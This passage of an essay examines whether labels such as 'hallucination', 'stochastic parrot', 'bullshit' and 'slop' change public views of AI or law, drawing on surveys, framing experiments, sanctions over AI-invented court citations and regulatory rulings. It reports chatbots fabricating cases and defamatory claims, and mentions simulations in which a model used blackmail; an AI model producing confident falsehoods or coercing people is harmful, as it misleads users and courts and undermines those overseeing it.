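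At least 34.7 percent of adults knew that a chatbot's definitive answer might be wrong but didn't claim to know the word "hallucinating". That is the minimum, which applies if everyone who claimed to know the word also knew that such answers might be wrong. More people said they had seen a convincing wrong answer than said they knew what the word meant, so many had probably learned about these errors by using a chatbot.

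The 46.6 percent figure may also overstate how many people know the word, because the question mentioned both "hallucinate" and "make things up". Someone who had heard only that ChatGPT makes things up could truthfully agree.

The word may still have helped some people, for example by making a newspaper article about chatbot errors easier to remember. But even if people who knew the word answered the other questions better, that wouldn't show they had learned anything from it, since people who follow AI news pick up both the word and the facts. The survey also covered only whether AI can be wrong, and someone who knows that it can may still badly misjudge how often it is.

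Seeing an error may affect people's trust in AI more than knowing the error's name. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 31 percent of participants described a significant loss of trust after experiences with hallucinations, 20 percent a minor loss and 49 percent no change. Some of those who lost trust hadn't known about hallucinations until the survey showed them an example. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". That participant was reacting to a false answer, and would probably have reacted the same way whatever the researchers had called the error.

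### What do people compare AI to?

If the labels had taken hold, people might use them when describing AI in their own words. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ... because ...". They recruited about 1,000 people a month through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, in 12 of the months between May 2023 and August 2024. The samples matched the US population on gender, ethnicity, education and age. After discarding 276 answers that looked like they were written by ChatGPT, the researchers had 11,790 usable metaphors.

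Software sorted the metaphors into 50 groups with similar meanings, which the researchers merged by hand into 20. The most common compared AI to a tool or a brain (10 percent each), a search engine (9 percent), an assistant or a robot (8 percent each) and a computer (7 percent). A library and a force that will shape the future each made up 5 percent, and a genie, a mirror and a child each made up 4 percent. The rest were a synthesizer, a teacher, a friend, a lifeform, an animal, an unexplored realm, a god, a character from folklore and a thief (0.5 percent).

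None of the 20 groups is a parrot. The closest is the mirror, which covers answers about AI imitating people. The synthesizer is also fairly close, since it includes answers about stringing ideas together. Both became less common over the period. One participant described the idea of a stochastic parrot without using the name, writing that AI was "a computer predicting the next word" with no understanding.

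Cheng and colleagues asked how AI works, and hardly anyone seems to have answered "stochastic parrot", though that label directly answers the question. The absence of the other labels means less, because "hallucination" and "slop" are names for what AI produces. Cheng and colleagues also stopped collecting answers only a few months after "slop" began to spread.

Cheng and colleagues also measured how human each metaphor made AI sound. They used a language model to estimate how well different pronouns would fit in place of "AI", and calculated

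score = log[(probability of "he" + probability of "she") / probability of "it"]

A metaphor counted as human-like if its score was above zero. "AI is a teacher" qualifies because "he is a teacher" is a much more likely sentence than "it is a teacher". To measure warmth and competence, the researchers compared each metaphor's meaning with lists of words that people associate with those qualities.

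In relative terms, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34 percent over the period and average warmth by 41 percent, while average competence fell by 8 percent. Warmth scores can run from −1 to 1 and the monthly averages were close to 0.1, so warmth rose by a few hundredths of a point. Still, people were describing AI in friendlier terms while "stochastic parrot" and "hallucination" were both getting plenty of press coverage. The labels didn't stop this trend, although it might have been stronger without them.

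The metaphors people chose also correlated with their trust in AI. Demographics, AI use and survey date explained 12 percent of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 metaphors raised this to 15 percent, and adding human-likeness, warmth and competence raised it to 21 percent. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, while those who compared it to a thief tended to trust it less.

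This doesn't show that the metaphors caused the trust. Suppose a student passes an exam with a chatbot's help and then calls the chatbot a teacher. She may have chosen that metaphor because she already trusted the chatbot, or the good experience may have led to both the metaphor and the trust. Either way, persuading her to call it a tool wouldn't make her trust it less. Participants also chose their metaphor before they answered the questions about trust, so the choice may have influenced their answers.

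Cheng and colleagues say their data can't support causal conclusions. They still advise AI companies to be careful with figurative language, and suggest that it may be more accurate to think of AI as a tool than as a genie or a god. Accuracy is a good enough reason to follow this advice, but it would take an experiment to find out whether following it changes anyone's trust in AI.

### Does human-like wording change people's views?

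Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, ran an experiment between January and May 2026. They edited published articles about LLMs and about recommendation systems (software that suggests films or products) into two versions with the same facts, using seven or eight pages on each subject. One version used verbs that usually describe people and presented the AI as doing things by itself. The other used more mechanical verbs and presented the AI as something people use. For example, the first said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", and the second replaced this with "the mechanisms behind them".

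The researchers recruited Americans without a background in computer science through Prolific and randomly assigned each person one of the texts. They excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine reading questions right, which left 815 people. Of these, 718 read one of the four edited texts. The other 97 read unedited extracts about severe risks, including an overview of possible AI catastrophes and an account of simulations in which a model used blackmail.

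Everyone answered questions before and after reading, which gave 13 outcomes. The outcomes covered who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, how much safety testing can achieve, and whether AI is good for society. For blame, participants read short scenarios, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours, and ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI from most responsible (1) to least responsible (3). The table shows the average change on three outcomes.

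| Text | Rank of the AI's responsibility (lower means more blame) | Confidence in safety testing | View of AI's effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs, human-like wording | +0.01 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| LLMs, plainer wording | +0.07 | +0.27 | +0.13 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | +0.01 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Recommendation systems, plainer wording | −0.03 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Severe risks | −0.07 | −0.32 | −0.40 |

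To estimate the effect of the wording, Hou and colleagues subtracted the average change after the plainer texts from the average change after the human-like ones. For the AI's share of the blame, this gives

(0.01 + 0.01)/2 − (0.07 − 0.03)/2 = −0.01

on a scale that runs from 1 to 3, which is almost nothing.

### How strong is the evidence for no effect?

A small difference could mean that the wording does nothing, or that the study was too small to tell. Conventional significance tests don't separate these possibilities well, so Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is a number saying how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another:

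Bayes factor for no effect = probability of the data if the wording has no effect / probability of the data if it has some effect

To calculate the lower half of the ratio, Hou and colleagues had to define "some effect" precisely. They assumed that possible effects follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation one-eighth the width of the answer scale. They treated a factor above 3 as moderate evidence, above 10 as strong evidence, and between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive.

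For the AI's share of the blame, the factor was 7.32 in favor of no effect. This isn't the probability that the wording does nothing, because that also depends on what a person believed beforehand:

odds afterwards = Bayes factor × odds beforehand

Someone who thought "no effect" and "some effect" equally likely should now put the probability of no effect at 88 percent, or odds of 7.32 to 1. For a critic who was 80 percent sure that wording matters, the same evidence should raise the probability of no effect from 20 percent to 65 percent.

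With the two technologies combined, the evidence favored no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, by factors of 3.8 to 9.2. It was inconclusive on the remaining one, whether AI will become as good as human teachers. Human-like wording didn't spread to the readers' own writing either. When people described a conversation with a chatbot after reading about LLMs, the evidence strongly favored both versions having the same effect on their language, by a factor of about 18.

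The result also agrees with a 2024 experiment that Hou and colleagues cite. In it, Nanna Inie, Emily Bender and two others found that anthropomorphic descriptions made no overall difference to people's trust in AI products. Bender has criticized such language for years, so she is unlikely to have played down its effects.

These findings count against the argument that talking about AI as an agent shifts blame away from companies. LaCroix and colleagues' version of that argument concerns the difference between describing AI as an agent and describing it as a tool, which is almost exactly what Hou and colleagues changed in their texts. For the texts about LLMs, the evidence favored no effect on how much people blamed developers, by a factor of 4.91. The results for blame of users and of the AI itself also leaned toward no effect but were inconclusive.

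How researchers ask about blame may affect the answers more than how an article is worded. In the Wisconsin survey, 65.3 percent agreed that generative AI systems should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions. But when Hou and colleagues asked people to rank the AI, the user and the developer by blame, people on average ranked the AI last. However, a ranking can't show whether readers came to blame everyone more.

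The four labels mostly concern LLMs, and the results for the LLM texts alone are less clear than the combined results. Seven of the 13 outcomes favored no effect, five were inconclusive, and the one about teachers leaned slightly towards an effect. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a bell curve half as wide, which is a fairer test for small effects, only two of the 13 LLM outcomes passed the threshold of 3. The experiment is therefore good evidence against moderate effects of human-like wording but weak evidence against small ones.

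### What did the texts about severe risks do?

The extracts about severe risks lowered people's average rating of AI's effect on society from 2.25 to 1.85. The drop was small, at a tenth of the width of the scale, but it is nearly certain that opinions moved, because the Bayes factor in favor of a change was 147,324. Confidence in safety testing also fell, with a Bayes factor of about 37, while blame hardly changed.

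The risk texts probably made readers more worried about people losing control of AI than they would otherwise have been. Agreement that this might happen fell by 0.14 points among those readers, but by 0.29 to 0.75 points in the other four groups. The scores before and after reading are not directly comparable, because the second questionnaire asked about more extreme possibilities than the first, such as people becoming unable to turn AI off. Hou and colleagues did not test the difference between the groups.

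Responses to the risk texts show that the method can detect a change of opinion after one sitting, so the lack of a wording effect can't simply be due to people refusing to change their answers. But some readers of the risk texts may have guessed what the researchers were looking for, which would have been harder for readers of the neutral articles.

The experiment has other limits. All participants were in the United States and spoke English as a first language, and 61 percent were under 40. Nearly nine in ten had used a chatbot, so most weren't relying only on what they read in the study. They had presumably also read about AI "thinking" and "learning" for years, and a few pages of plainer prose may not undo that. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that repeated exposure could have effects that don't appear in a single session.

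The main limit in applying this result to the four labels is the kind of wording tested. "Hallucination" attributes a human experience to a machine, so the result applies to it fairly directly, although the researchers never tested the word by itself. "Stochastic parrot", "bullshit" and "slop" make AI sound worse, and the edited articles contained nothing like an insult. Readers can also tell from an insult what the writer thinks of AI, which might influence them more than a change of verb.

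### Why do other experiments find larger effects?

Several experiments have found that the way a text presents AI affects opinion, but the texts they compared also made different claims. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* tested two one-sentence frames on a national sample of Americans. The "social progress" frame said that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, while the "Pandora's box" frame said that it could lead to the end of humanity. Support for developing AI was slightly higher after the first frame (59 percent) than after the second (55 percent), and was 58 percent among people who read neither. Pictures, which included menacing film robots, made no difference without the text.

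Longer texts can have larger effects. Hou and colleagues chose texts about risk partly because an earlier American experiment had found such texts persuasive. In that experiment, in May 2024, about 3,000 people read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits, one on its dangers, or neither. They then rated AI's likely effects on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life on a seven-point scale. The positive article raised the average rating by 0.40 points and the negative one lowered it by 0.80. The negative article also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the positive one had no reliable effect on it.

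The articles differed in their facts as well as their wording, so the experiment shows that one-sided information can move opinion. The negative article warned, for example, that students might stop learning to write, which gives a reader who hadn't thought of that a reason to expect less from AI in schools. A label is rarely more than a word or two and usually comes without reasons like this.

Two German experiments at first seem to show that wording matters. Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, gave 862 people an article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors. Half read a version that stressed progress, and half read one that stressed risk. Each version had three variants, which described the chatbot in human-like terms, machine-like terms or neither. The table compares readers' trust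 in AI, on a seven-point scale, with that of people who read the risk version with neither description. The figures are sums of the effects the researchers estimated.

| Article | Neither description | Human-like | Machine-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0 | +0.28 | +0.48 |
| Progress | +0.43 | +0.31 | +0.43 |

Machine-like wording raised trust by 0.48 points when the article stressed risk and made no difference when it stressed progress. This result conflicts less with Hou and colleagues' than it seems to, because the wording made claims about the chatbot's qualities. The machine-like version described it as precise and objective, and the human-like version described it as empathetic and warm. A reader who has just learned about the dangers of medical chatbots may reasonably be reassured that this one is precise, if the claim is true.

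In the second German experiment, 868 people read an article about AI and labor shortages that again stressed either progress or risk, then chatted with a bot about brain–computer interfaces. Which version they read had no direct effect on their trust in the bot. There was a small indirect effect, in that the progress version reduced fear and less fearful people trusted the bot more. Some people chatted with "Kai", who had a human face and a warm manner, and others with "InfoBot", which had a picture of a chip. People felt a stronger personal connection with Kai but trusted the two about equally.

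The article and the conversation were about different subjects, so this wasn't a strong test of framing. But the result fits the idea that wording matters less to people who can judge a chatbot for themselves.

### Echoes and amplifiers

The largest set of tests comes from the FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that advises campaigners on communication. Its report *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) draws on 8,255 people, 7,867 of whom took part in survey experiments between July 2022 and March 2023. Many of them therefore answered before ChatGPT existed or in its first few months. Each participant in the main groups read a short message about AI, and a comparison group read nothing.

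FrameWorks tested an "echo" metaphor, which is close to "parrot" because both repeat what came before. A message that AI echoes society's biases raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm, but only by 1.75 points on a 100-point scale, which could easily be due to chance. A version saying that AI also echoes the interests of powerful people raised it by 6.50 points. Both versions used the same metaphor, so the added claim about power probably explains much of the larger increase. An "amplifier" metaphor reduced agreement that AI is unbiased by about 4 points.

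Even the 6.50 points can't all be credited to the echo metaphor, because the comparison group saw neither the metaphor nor the explanation around it. A third group reading the same message with "repeats" in place of "echoes" would have helped separate the two effects. That distinction matters a lot for judging a label, though not much for finding messages that work, which was FrameWorks' goal.

FrameWorks also tested the statement that AI finds patterns in large amounts of data but isn't aware or conscious as humans are, which is somewhat similar in spirit to "stochastic parrot". In interviews, people who had said that AI might one day take over seemed reassured by this. FrameWorks recommends the statement partly for that reason, but warns that it might also strengthen the belief that AI is objective and free of error. The statement doesn't justify the reassurance, because a system can do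 harm without being conscious. This is the nearest thing to evidence that a deflationary description can make people less worried about a danger, but it comes from interviews, without a comparison to people who got a different message.

### The missing experiment

No known experiment has tested whether using the word "hallucination", "stochastic parrot", "bullshit" or "slop" makes any difference to what people believe about AI. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists earlier research on how people handle AI errors. Some of those studies varied whether users got a description of the system's typical failures, and others showed people invented material to see whether they would copy it or correct it. These are good tests of how people deal with false output, but none of them compared one of the four labels with a plainer name for the same thing.

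It wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could give everyone the same news report about a chatbot that invented a court case, with the same figures on how often it makes mistakes, and change only one sentence:

| Version | What the report says about the error |
|---|---|
| Plain | The chatbot cited a court case that doesn't exist. |
| "Hallucination" | The chatbot hallucinated a court case. |
| "Bullshit" | The chatbot bullshitted about a court case. |
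| Explanation | The chatbot cited a court case that doesn't exist. It writes likely text and doesn't reliably check whether it is true. |

The last version is there because a label may add a claim as well as a tone. If "bullshit" and the explanation changed people's answers by the same amount, people would probably be taking the word as shorthand for the explanation. If only "bullshit" changed them, the cause would more likely be its rudeness. For "slop", the versions could be "AI slop", "AI-generated articles" and "low-quality AI-generated articles", each shown with the same articles. Researchers testing "stochastic parrot" should also ask people what the system could do with access to a company's computers, because critics of that label worry most about people underestimating what AI can do.

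Participants would estimate, before and after reading, how many of the chatbot's next 100 answers will be wrong. If the researchers know the true number is 10, they can calculate whether each person's estimate got closer to it. The average estimate wouldn't be enough, because raising everyone's estimate helps people who guessed too low and misleads those who guessed too high. Participants could then choose which answers to check, with each check taking a little time or money, which would show whether the word affects what they do. They should also rate the blame due to the user, the company and the chatbot separately, to avoid the problem with rankings.

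The main difficulty is the number of people. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect at the usual level of significance, an experiment needs roughly

people in each group = 15.7 / *d*²

where *d* is the effect in standard deviations. Brugman and colleagues' review of metaphor experiments, mostly on other political subjects, gives some idea of what to expect. Their average effect of 0.11 would require about 1,300 people in each group. For metaphorical words alone, with an average effect of 0.04, the number is 9,800, although their higher estimate for beliefs, 0.27, would need only about 215. Hou and colleagues' two LLM groups had 175 and 162 people, enough to detect an effect of about 0.31.

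An experiment with a single news report would still not measure the effect of reading a word hundreds of times. Researchers could come closer with a browser add-on that replaced "hallucinate" with "make an error" on every page a volunteer read for three months, while a second group's add-on changed nothing. AI companies could already run a simpler test. Many chatbots display a warning that the chatbot can make mistakes. A company could change this to "can hallucinate" for a random half of its users and count how many people in each half open the sources.

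## Have the labels changed law and regulation?

Courts, legislatures and regulators publish their decisions, so it is easier to trace a word's influence on the law than on public opinion. That influence can take three forms, from weakest to strongest. In the first, officials simply use the word, as when a judge complains that a brief contained "hallucinations". In the second, the word defines a legal duty or category, so who must do what depends on what counts as a hallucination. In the third, a law, penalty or settlement turns out differently than it would have if everyone had said "false output".

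Anyone can read a policy document to check whether it quotes or defines one of these labels, but it is much harder to show that the label changed an outcome. The best evidence would be a draft or an email in which an official explains how the label affected a decision. Without that, we can check whether the proposal is older than the label, or compare similar decisions made with and without it.

### Invented citations in court

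"Hallucination" has gone further in law than the other three labels, mainly because lawyers keep citing cases that don't exist. The first prominent ruling on this was *Mata v. Avianca*, in June 2023. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* was a real case, and the reply was yes. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's online database of such rulings, the lawyers stood by the cases when the other side couldn't find them, and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions.

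Castel did this under an existing rule. Under Rule 11 of the federal court rules, lawyers who file a document certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law supports their arguments. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, quotes Castel's reasoning that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" That reasoning doesn't depend on knowing what an AI hallucination is.

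Later cases allow a rough comparison. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), from a legal software vendor, summarizes 19 US matters in which courts penalized lawyers. In three of them, the court did not decide whether AI had produced the false citations:

- A federal appeals court publicly admonished a lawyer who denied using AI, and held that citing nonexistent cases was misconduct however the lawyer had come by them.
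- Another appeals court fined two lawyers $15,000 each after they refused to answer its questions, including whether they had used AI.
- Nebraska's Supreme Court dismissed a divorce appeal and referred the lawyer for discipline.

The Nebraska court took a similar approach on 4 December 2026 in *State v. Smith*, which Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) describes. A lawyer couldn't explain how two fictitious cases had got into her brief, but said she hadn't used generative AI to write that part. The court struck the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred her for discipline.

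These rulings suggest that courts are no more lenient when nobody has shown that AI was involved. We would expect more leniency in such cases if the word "hallucination" were the reason for the penalties. The comparison is imperfect, since the judges may have suspected AI anyway.

The largest penalty on Vaquill's list also depended on plainer categories. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon court charged one lawyer $500 for each fake case and $1,000 for each fake quotation. With 15 fake cases and quotations falsely attributed to eight real ones, that came to

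15 × $500 + 8 × $1,000 = $15,500

and the other side's legal fees brought the total to $110,204.38.

Judges do use the word "hallucination", though. In one English dispute between tax lawyers, the judge called the use of "generative AI hallucinations" unacceptable, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which summarizes a report in *The Guardian*. In February 2026 a US appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, cited Charlotin's count of "cases of hallucination by lawyers", as Vaquill notes. The judges evidently meant that lawyers had filed false AI output, although the phrase literally describes lawyers hallucinating. At least in court, the word now has little to do with perception.

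### How many cases are there?

Charlotin's database held about 712 rulings at the end of 2025, roughly 90 percent of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). The number of rulings per quarter has been falling in 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools for the decline. But the database grew by about 1,620 rulings over the same period, and the quarterly figures add up to only 1,390. The rest are probably older rulings that he found late, so the counts for the most recent quarters may also rise as he finds more.

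Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. The database misses false citations that nobody noticed, but it also suggests that people reading the headlines could easily overestimate the problem. In the United Kingdom, a separate list of suspected and confirmed cases reached 100 in October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

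In these lists, the word does define a category, and cases that don't belong can end up in it. According to Newsroom America, the website newswire.nz found that another tracker, run by Axis Intelligence, had listed *State v. Smith* as an AI incident. The tracker's entry accurately reported the lawyer's denial but still named generative AI as the system involved. Now that people have a name for citations invented by AI, they may be too quick to blame AI for every invented citation.

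The category can also leave out serious misuse. In another case that Bot Mutiny describes, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a victim's mother and asked it for a statement that would make "a judge or reader weep". The Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way, an objection that would apply even if every fact in the statement were correct.

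### Which words do the rules use?

Courts, legislators and legal publishers have all had to decide what to call false citations in their own rules and notices.

| Text | Wording |
|---|---|
| Florida court rule, May 2026 | Filings must verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited" |
| Westlaw's notice on affected rulings | "unverified citations, likely generated by AI tools" |
| Lexis's notice on affected rulings | "unverifiable citations that may be invalid" |
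| California bill SB 574, as lawmakers passed it | Lawyers must correct "false or hallucinated output" |

The first three come from UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Westlaw and Lexis, the two main US legal databases, had a practical reason to be careful. When Castel attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his ruling as a warning, both databases at first imported its text and added links, some of which led to other fake cases. Lexis now plans to tell users which kind of fake they have found, such as an invented case or an invented quotation from a real one. These labels are more useful than "hallucination" because a reader who knows the case is real can check the quotation.

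The California bill went furthest in giving the word legal force. The California State Assembly's analysis of an earlier version describes a duty to correct "any erroneous or hallucinated output", and California Courts' *California lawmakers pass bill governing lawyers' use of AI* (2026) has similar wording, quoted in the table. The governor signed the bill on 30 September 2026, according to California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 574* (2026). If the enacted text keeps the phrase, "hallucinated" helps define what a lawyer must correct.

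It is unclear what "hallucinated" adds to "false". Courts usually try to give every word in a statute some effect, so a lawyer could argue that "hallucinated output" must include something that isn't false. Some researchers count a true statement as a hallucination if its source doesn't support it. On that reading, a lawyer would have to "correct" a true sentence, perhaps by finding a proper source for it. A judge would more likely treat the two words as near-synonyms, but the wording "false or unsupported" would have avoided the question.

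The best evidence that the word "hallucination" changed the outcome in California is a remark by the bill's sponsor, Senator Tom Umberg, whom Captain Compliance quotes as telling Reuters that lawyers still "submit materials that have hallucinations". He named hallucinations as a reason for the bill, but he might have been just as worried if they had been called "made-up cases". NetForLawyers argues that the duty to verify AI output is not much different from what law schools have taught for generations. Holland & Hart, a law firm, replies that a statute is more uniform and easier to enforce than a patchwork of court rules and ethics opinions. That is a good argument for a statute, but it applies whatever the statute calls the errors.

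The bill's stricter provisions don't depend on the word either. They bar lawyers from delegating the practice of law to generative AI, and require the lawyer responsible for a filing to personally read and verify every citation, a duty the Daily Journal describes as nondelegable.

Florida adopted a new duty in plain words. The Fifth Circuit wrote about "hallucination" but declined to adopt a rule on AI because it thought the existing rules were enough. The word therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for a new rule. To show that it mattered in California, we would need evidence such as a committee record in which members say that talk of hallucinations changed their votes.

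### Warning labels in Italy

Italy has used the term "hallucination" in consumer protection. In April 2026 the Italian Competition Authority (2026) announced that it had closed three investigations into whether chatbot companies adequately warned users about "hallucinations". The investigations concerned China's DeepSeek, France's Mistral, and the company behind NOVA AI, which gives users access to several chatbots. The companies agreed to display clearer warnings, and the authority did not find that any of them had broken the law. DeepSeek also promised to invest in reducing hallucinations, but acknowledged that current technology can't prevent them entirely.

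Before the investigation, DeepSeek's chat window showed only a short notice that the text was AI-generated and for reference, according to ECC-Net Italia. The authority thought this wasn't enough, reasoning that people need to know about the risk of hallucinations to choose between competing products, as BDK Advokati's *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue* explains. The term "hallucination" therefore defined what companies had to disclose.

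The definition was loose. ECC-Net Italia describes hallucinations as plausible answers that may contain inaccurate, misleading or invented content. But in one of its examples from the case, someone asked DeepSeek about Tiananmen Square in 1989 and it replied, "Let's talk about something else." That is a refusal, and perhaps censorship, but not a false statement. The difference matters for DeepSeek's promise to reduce hallucinations, because a chatbot that changes the subject more often will make fewer false statements.

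A company can also meet the duty without using the word. Mistral agreed to a notice saying, in effect, that its chatbot may make mistakes and users should check its responses, according to The Next Web's *Italy's antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI*. Consumer law already barred companies from leaving out information customers need, so an investigation into "unreliable answers" could well have ended the same way. A specific name for the risk may have helped officials explain what DeepSeek's old notice left out, but confirming this would require their internal papers.

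### Lawsuits and complaints about false statements

People have also taken legal action over what chatbots wrote about them. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia in 2023 after ChatGPT, summarizing a lawsuit for a journalist, falsely said that the founder of a gun-rights group had accused Walters of embezzling the group's money. Walters noted in his complaint that OpenAI knew ChatGPT sometimes made up facts and called this "hallucination". In May 2025 the judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist hadn't believed the summary and partly because OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could be inaccurate.

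This is an example of quotation, but it suggests how the word could one day change a legal outcome. Defamation usually depends on whether a reasonable reader would take a statement as fact. If everyone knew that chatbots "hallucinate", companies could more easily argue that no reasonable reader would take a chatbot's statements as fact. That argument would be premature, because only about 40 percent of Americans in the Wisconsin survey said they knew what the word meant.

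Other disputes have had less effect on the law. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in 2025 over its chatbot's false claim that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol. Meta settled that August and took him on as an adviser, so no court ruled on the case.

In Europe, the privacy group noyb complained to regulators in April 2024 that ChatGPT gave a wrong birthday for a public figure and that OpenAI wouldn't correct it. That complaint was still undecided in March 2025, when noyb filed another for a Norwegian man after ChatGPT falsely said he had murdered two of his sons. The group used "AI hallucinations" in its headline about the second complaint, but its legal argument relied on the EU data protection rule that personal data must be accurate. A regulator applying that rule has to decide whether the birthday is wrong, regardless of what anyone calls the mistake.

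In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia considered whether Air Canada was liable after its chatbot misinformed a passenger about refunds for bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered Air Canada to pay for negligent misrepresentation, a legal category much older than chatbots. The airline failed to escape responsibility even by explicitly blaming the chatbot, though critics of "hallucination" worry that such words let companies do so.

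### Why NIST chose "confabulation"

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, chose the term "confabulation" over "hallucination" in its July 2024 profile of generative AI, a voluntary guide to managing risk for organizations. Confabulation is one of the 12 risks in the profile. NIST defined it as confidently stated but false content that may mislead users, and included output that departs from the user's prompt or contradicts what the system wrote earlier. NIST explained in a footnote that some commenters thought "hallucination" and "fabrication" attributed human characteristics to AI systems, which NIST treats as a risk in itself.

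"Confabulation" only partly solves that problem, because it too is a word for something people do. But NIST's definition is better than the word suggests. It covers a chatbot misreading a lease the user supplied, which a psychiatrist wouldn't call confabulation.

The NIST profile uses "confabulation" as the name of a category, but following the profile is voluntary. Companies that organize their risk assessments around NIST's list have a reason to copy its vocabulary. The term doesn't seem to have spread far elsewhere. The Italian authority, the Fifth Circuit and the drafters of the California bill all used some form of "hallucination" afterwards. NIST itself had to mention "hallucinations" in its definition so that readers would know what it meant.

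### Laws on AI content avoid the word "slop"

The main laws on AI-generated content use terms other than "slop". Politicians who complain about "AI slop" in speeches are repeating a popular insult, but a law that used the word to set a duty would have to define it.

The EU's 2024 AI Act requires companies whose systems generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output as AI-generated in a form that software can detect. People who publish deepfakes must disclose that they are artificial. The same rule covers AI-written text published to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The drafters can't have taken this exception from Willison's similar idea that slop is AI content nobody has reviewed, because the European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, about two months before he made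 the case for "slop".

In the United States, Senator Brian Schatz introduced the AI Labeling Act in July 2026. Maui Now's *Schatz introduces AI-generated content transparency bill* (2026) says the bill would require visible and machine-readable labels on AI-generated images, video and audio, and would treat violations as unfair or deceptive business practices. Schatz's examples were all deceptions, such as a fake photo of an explosion near the Pentagon that briefly moved financial markets in 2023. He had introduced an earlier AI Labeling Act in 2023, so the idea also predates the popular use of "slop". The word could still have won the 2026 version some support, but we would need statements from new supporters to show that.

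California's new laws have similarly neutral names. Besides SB 574, the governor signed a stronger AI Transparency Act and a ban on deleting digital watermarks, according to the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). Another measure requires public comments at local government meetings to come from real people. This measure comes closest to the complaint about slop, because large numbers of automated comments can crowd out residents' comments even if each one is well written.

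Laws that require AI content to be marked deal with origin and deception, whereas people who complain about slop usually mean poor quality or excessive volume. Such laws could require a label on a carefully made AI picture of someone's old family shop but not on a careless travel guide written by a person. Legislators, like the private platforms that restrict AI content, have chosen criteria that are easier to define than quality. In the United States they also have a constitutional reason not to regulate quality, because the First Amendment protects bad writing.

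In the British experiment on labeled texts, even a neutral AI label made people think a text was less accurate. A legal duty to label could therefore lower trust in accurate AI content without using a loaded word like "slop".

### "Stochastic parrot" and "bullshit"

There is much less evidence that "stochastic parrot" has influenced the law. Bender keeps a list of her presentations to policymakers, so some officials have heard her arguments directly. But hearing a talk is weak evidence that they acted on it, and they could have adopted her arguments without the phrase.

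The phrase served as a credential when Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell replied on 31 March 2023 to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They signed as "listed authors of Stochastic Parrots" and asked for rules that would make clear when content is synthetic and force companies to disclose their training data. The EU's AI Act now contains duties of both kinds, but the European Commission had already proposed disclosure of deepfakes in April 2021, only a month after "Stochastic Parrots" appeared. Legislators later added the duty to summarize training data, at a time when writers, artists and publishers were also demanding it. Neither duty depends on whether a model is a stochastic parrot, though the paper's reputation may have helped.

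"Bullshit" is hard to adopt as a regulatory term because officials rarely put swear words in rules. The law also already has a name for much of what Frankfurt described. In *Derry v. Peek* (1889), the House of Lords held that a false statement could be fraudulent if the speaker made it recklessly, without caring whether it was true or false. A company that invents a safety figure because it sounds good can therefore commit fraud even if it never checked the real one. Unlike Frankfurt's definition, this rule applies only to false statements, so it doesn't cover a chatbot's guess that turns out to be true.

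In 2024 the legal scholars Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell used a milder term, "careless speech", for plausible, confident output with subtle errors, oversimplifications or biased answers. They asked whether companies should have a legal duty to make their models more truthful. Their term keeps much of the idea behind "bullshit" and would be much easier to put in a statute.

### Do vague words serve the people who use them?

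LaCroix and colleagues use "glosslighting" to mean retreating from a word's familiar meaning to its technical one, and they think this makes vague, evocative words useful to the AI industry. They compare it to insinuation, in which a speaker hints at something and can later deny having said it. Glosslighting can happen without a plan to deceive, because it requires only a word with two meanings, an audience of both experts and laypeople, and a reward for attracting attention.

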